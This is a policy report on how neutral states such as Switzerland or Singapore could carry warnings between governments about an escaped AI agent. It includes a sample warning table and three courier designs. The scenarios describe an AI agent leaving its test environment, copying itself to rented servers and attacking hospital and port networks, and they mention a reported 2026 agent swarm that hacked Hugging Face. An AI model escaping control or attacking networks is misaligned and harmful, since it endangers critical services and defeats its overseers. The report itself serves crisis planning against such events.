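
None of these proposals would have a neutral state carry AI warnings. The sample warning and the three designs below are this report's own, based on the record of the Swiss and other couriers.

A neutral courier is most obviously useful between states without diplomatic relations. An AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own, can attack networks in any country it can reach online. If one escaped from an American company and broke into Iranian hospital networks, the US government could warn Iran through the Swiss under their existing mandate, while the American–Chinese channel would not help Iran.

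A neutral state has a less obvious use when a direct line exists but nobody answers it. According to Elmgren and Koh, American calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American and a Chinese aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. A separate line between the defence ministries needs 48 hours' notice for a call. China left that line unused during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, and again when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023.

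A Swiss ambassador would probably not have done better in 2001, when the American ambassador in Beijing could still go to the foreign ministry and negotiated the release of the American crew. While the embassies are open, a neutral state is at best the third choice, after the direct line and the sender's own ambassador. A neutral state becomes useful if China is refusing American contacts as a protest, because Chinese officials can accept a written message from the Swiss without ending the protest. They can also refuse it, as North Korean diplomats reportedly refused Trump's letter in 2025.

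The strongest reason to prepare a neutral courier is that the United States and China might break off relations completely, for example over Taiwan. They would then need protecting powers, and choosing them could take months. Ecuador and Mexico took 80 days after their break in 2024, even though both were willing. An escaped AI agent could do most of its damage in the first day, so the two governments would have to name a courier before the break.

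Finally, a sender might want to hide its part in an accident. A government could ask a neutral state to warn others about an attack without naming the company responsible. This could work for technical advice, because a defender can block a hostile network address without knowing who supplied the address. It would work badly for a request not to retaliate, because the recipient would want to know who was asking. If the neutral state presented the warning as its own, it would also be deceiving the recipient, as Washington asked Brazil to do in 1962.

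### A sample warning

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent in a closed environment. The agent gets out, copies itself to rented servers and starts attacking foreign networks, some of them Chinese. Something similar happened in July 2026, when a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the invented case, Washington sends Beijing this warning through a neutral state:

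| Field | Sample text | What China learns | What the courier learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | An AI agent left a company's test environment at 02:10 UTC and is attacking foreign networks. No government agency ordered this. | An American company has lost control of an agent, and when to start searching Chinese logs | The same, before the public or the stock market |
| Which systems | About 40 copies on rented servers are trying to enter port and hospital networks in four countries. | Roughly how capable the agent is, and how much Washington knows about its targets | Whether its own ports and hospitals may be at risk |
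| Technical signs | A list of 212 network addresses, nine file fingerprints and one software flaw that nobody has repaired | How to detect and block the agent, and a flaw that Chinese hackers could exploit | The same flaw |
| Whether it is contained | At 03:00 UTC the company had stopped 31 copies. It cannot reach the other nine. | How long the danger may last, and the limits of American control | That the sender needs help |
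| What is asked | Block the addresses, keep all logs, do not retaliate, and reply by 04:00 UTC. | What Washington fears most | How quickly it has to deliver |

The fields carry different risks. Naming the company in the first field would help Chinese investigators, but it could also ruin the company and attract people who want to steal the model. Washington could leave the name out at first without making the warning much less useful.

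Listing the targets is more delicate. If the warning names a Chinese port that has not noticed the attack, Chinese officials will wonder whether American spies are inside the port's network. The information may instead come from the agent's own records, which the company keeps. If so, the warning should say that and ideally include the relevant lines.

The technical signs are the most useful part of a warning and the most dangerous to share. A file fingerprint, a short code computed from a file, lets defenders recognise copies of that file while revealing little. But anyone who learns of an unrepaired software flaw can use it to break in. Washington might withhold details of the flaw for a few hours while the software's maker prepares a repair. Chinese defenders could then block only the agent's known addresses, and the agent could move to new ones.

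The fourth field goes out of date fastest. "Contained" could mean that the company has stopped every copy, or only that it has seen no new attacks. Giving the number of remaining copies and the time of the count is safer. If the courier takes an hour to deliver the warning, nine remaining copies may have become ninety, and a recipient who took the figure as current would stop searching too early.

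If the Chinese government warned Washington about a Chinese AI agent, it would face similar choices. It might also worry that Americans who want tighter chip controls would use the admission against it. In September 2026, three American agencies publicly accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on a large scale, so a Chinese official would have reason to expect little sympathy.

### Speed, secrecy, accuracy and belief

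A neutral state can pass on a message quickly. According to American accounts, Iran's message in January 2020 that it had finished retaliating reached the State Department's envoy in two minutes. But even a short delay can matter when an AI agent is spreading between networks. If the number of networks it has entered doubles every 20 minutes, an extra hour leaves eight times as many to clean up.

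Much of the delay would come before and after the courier carries the message. The company has to notice the escape and tell its government, whose officials have to agree on a text. A Swiss ambassador would normally deliver the text to China's foreign ministry. The ministry would then have to find the cyberspace regulator, which would have to alert the ports and hospitals. China could shorten this by agreeing to let the courier go straight to the regulator.

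*Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (2026) describes a crisis exercise that the Institute for Security and Technology ran for diplomats and technical experts in Geneva in February 2026. In the scenario, four fictional nuclear-armed countries lost internet and military communications after damage to undersea cables. Participants found it increasingly hard to distinguish deliberate deception from technical failure. Intermediaries helped them authenticate messages but could also cause significant delays. The findings are preliminary and come from one exercise, but the participants' difficulty resembles that of a government under attack by an AI agent that nobody claims to control.

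Secrecy matters less for some fields than for others. Thousands of network defenders would need the list of addresses, so it could not stay secret for long. Only a few leaders need to see the request not to retaliate, and even fewer people need to know about the unrepaired flaw. Sending all five fields in one document would give each reader more than they need. Welti's rule of complete confidentiality would be easier to keep if the courier never received the description of the flaw.

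AI warnings raise a different accuracy problem from the one in 1945, when the Stockholm translation softened Japan's condition for surrender. A diplomat can notice that a sentence sounds wrong but will probably miss one wrong digit among 212 network addresses. That error could leave the agent's server connected and cut off a hospital instead. Nobody should retype such a list or send it by fax. If it is sent as a file, a computer can compare it with a fingerprint of the original and immediately detect any change.

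Translation would still cause misunderstandings in the other fields. "Agent" could mean a program or a spy, and "escaped" could suggest that the program wanted to leave. The two governments could avoid this by agreeing on a bilingual form in advance. Elmgren and Koh suggest building one from existing frameworks, including the OECD's reporting framework.

The hardest test is whether the recipient would believe the warning. Any government that attacked with an AI agent could claim that the agent had escaped, so the claim alone is almost no evidence of an escape. In the earlier example of a stray missile, belief in an accident rose from 30 to 67 per cent only because of a courier's checks.

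An AI warning has an advantage over a message about a missile, because it can help the recipient stop the attack. An honest sender has every reason to provide technical signs that work. An attacker who provided them would be wrecking its own operation. Suppose 80 per cent of honest senders would supply working signs, but only 15 per cent of attackers. Starting again from 30 per cent, Bayes' rule gives:

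0.80 × 0.30 / (0.80 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 0.70) = 0.240 / 0.345 ≈ 0.70

Chinese engineers can test the signs against their own logs, so the recipient's belief in an accident rises to about 70 per cent without any help from the courier. The percentages are invented, and a clever attacker could hand over the signs after getting what it wanted, or hand over only half of them. Still, useful technical detail could persuade the recipient as much as a neutral state's reputation could.

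### If the courier carries a sealed message

In the first design, Washington encrypts the warning so that only Beijing can read it, and the neutral state delivers the file unopened. The best argument for this design is that the courier can't leak, soften or misunderstand a message it can't read. The neutral state doesn't need AI experts, and its intelligence service would gain nothing from spying on its own diplomats. A government that distrusts Switzerland because of Crypto AG might accept a Swiss courier only on these terms.

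Washington could also add a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that stops matching if anyone changes the text. Beijing would then know that the message came unaltered from the American office holding the key. It would not know whether the president had approved the message. The Iranian roadmap of 2003 raised the same kind of doubt.

However, two governments able to do all this hardly need a neutral state to carry their messages. Once they have exchanged keys, they can send the same file over the internet, by satellite or through their own embassies. The neutral state offers only political cover and another route, and it cannot answer questions about the contents or make sure the right official sees them.

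A cautious security officer would refuse to open a sealed file from a rival during a computer attack, and the courier could not promise that the file was harmless. Plain text on an isolated device, as in CATALINK, would reduce the risk, but the device would have to be in place before the crisis.

### If the courier reads and delivers it

The second design, which Switzerland has used in Tehran since 1980, lets an ambassador do things he could not do with a sealed file. If he understands that a message is urgent, he can insist on seeing someone at three in the morning. He can ask Washington about a missing time or an unclear sentence before he delivers the text, and tell it afterwards whether the Chinese official seemed alarmed or sceptical.

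Governments also know how to run such an arrangement. It needs no shared cipher and few new devices, and it can continue in reduced form from outside the host capital, as it did in 2026.

A drawback is that the neutral state would learn about a dangerous flaw and perhaps about a vulnerable American company. The neutral state's own networks might also be among the targets. If the Swiss government read a warning about an attack on ports and hospitals, it would have a duty to protect Switzerland's own, and could hardly do so without telling people. Washington would have to accept this in advance or warn Switzerland separately.

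The ambassador may also explain things he doesn't understand. If a Chinese official asks whether the agent can copy itself again, an eager diplomat might say he thinks the Americans have it under control. He should refuse to interpret the technical parts and instead give the official an American engineer's telephone number, although the two sides would then be talking directly.

### If the courier checks it

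In the third design, the neutral state has its own experts examine the evidence and tell the recipient what they found. This is the only design in which the neutral state itself gives China a reason to believe that the agent escaped. The same attack may have hit the neutral state's own networks. Its experts could then compare the listed addresses with its network logs, which would be evidence that did not come from Washington. The company might also let them see records of the escape that it would never show to Chinese officials.

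The first objection is that checking a warning could take too long. Experts could check a list of addresses within about an hour, but reconstructing how an agent left a test environment could take days or weeks. If the neutral state held back the warning until it was sure, it would do more harm than if it never checked.

Their findings would also not tell China what it most needs to know. Network records can show that an agent came from a certain company's servers, but they can't easily rule out that an official secretly told the company to release it.

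A government might stop using the neutral state as a courier if the state contradicted it. The state's experts would also attract spies from both sides. And if they vouched for an American claim that an incident was an accident, and it turned out to be an attack, Beijing would have little reason to believe the next warning.

The courier could avoid the delay by delivering the warning immediately and unchanged, then sending its own findings in a separate note. The note might still matter, because a government that blocks an attack within the hour may take days to decide whether to retaliate.

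For the United States and China, the most sensible reserve line would probably combine parts of all three. The courier would read and deliver a short plain text with the first, fourth and fifth fields. American engineers would send the technical signs directly to Chinese engineers, signed and encrypted, and the courier's text would include their fingerprint so that China could match the two. Checking would come afterwards, if both sides asked for it. If the engineers had no contact, the courier would also have to carry the encrypted file.

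### Switzerland and Singapore as candidates

Switzerland has the experience and the secure network, and it provided the venue for the American–Chinese AI talks of 2024. It is the obvious choice for pairs such as the United States and Iran, because its mandate already exists and the parties would only have to agree on a form for AI warnings.

Switzerland's position is weaker between Washington and Beijing. Switzerland imposed sanctions on Russia, so China would have to consider whether the Swiss would also join sanctions in a war over Taiwan, when a courier would be needed most. The American tariffs of 2025 gave Chinese officials another reason to wonder how much pressure Switzerland could resist.

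Singapore would be better at handling the text of a warning, because English and Mandarin are both official languages there and the government could easily find officials able to compare the American and Chinese versions. Its AI safety institute belongs to the same international network as its American counterpart, but China is not a member. Singapore has some practice in bringing adversaries together, since it hosted the first meeting between Trump and Kim Jong Un in 2018, but it has nothing like Switzerland's record as a protecting power.

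Singapore is also not neutral in the Swiss sense, since it gives American warships and military aircraft access to its bases. China might still accept it as a go-between, as the Taliban accepted Qatar despite the large American air base there. But a war in the region would threaten Singapore's trade and perhaps its territory, so Singapore, like Qatar and the Emirates, would have a reason to make each side sound calmer than it was.

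Time zones slightly favour Switzerland over Singapore. In winter, the working day in Bern overlaps with late afternoon in Beijing and the morning in Washington, while office hours in Singapore fall during the American evening and night. Either country could solve this with a duty officer at each embassy.

Singapore seems the better choice for carrying technical warnings between the United States and China while they still have diplomatic relations, and Switzerland seems better if they break them off. Both judgements depend heavily on how Beijing sees Singapore and Switzerland, and there is little public evidence about that. Washington and Beijing could find out more by sending a harmless test message through each country every month, timing it and counting the errors.
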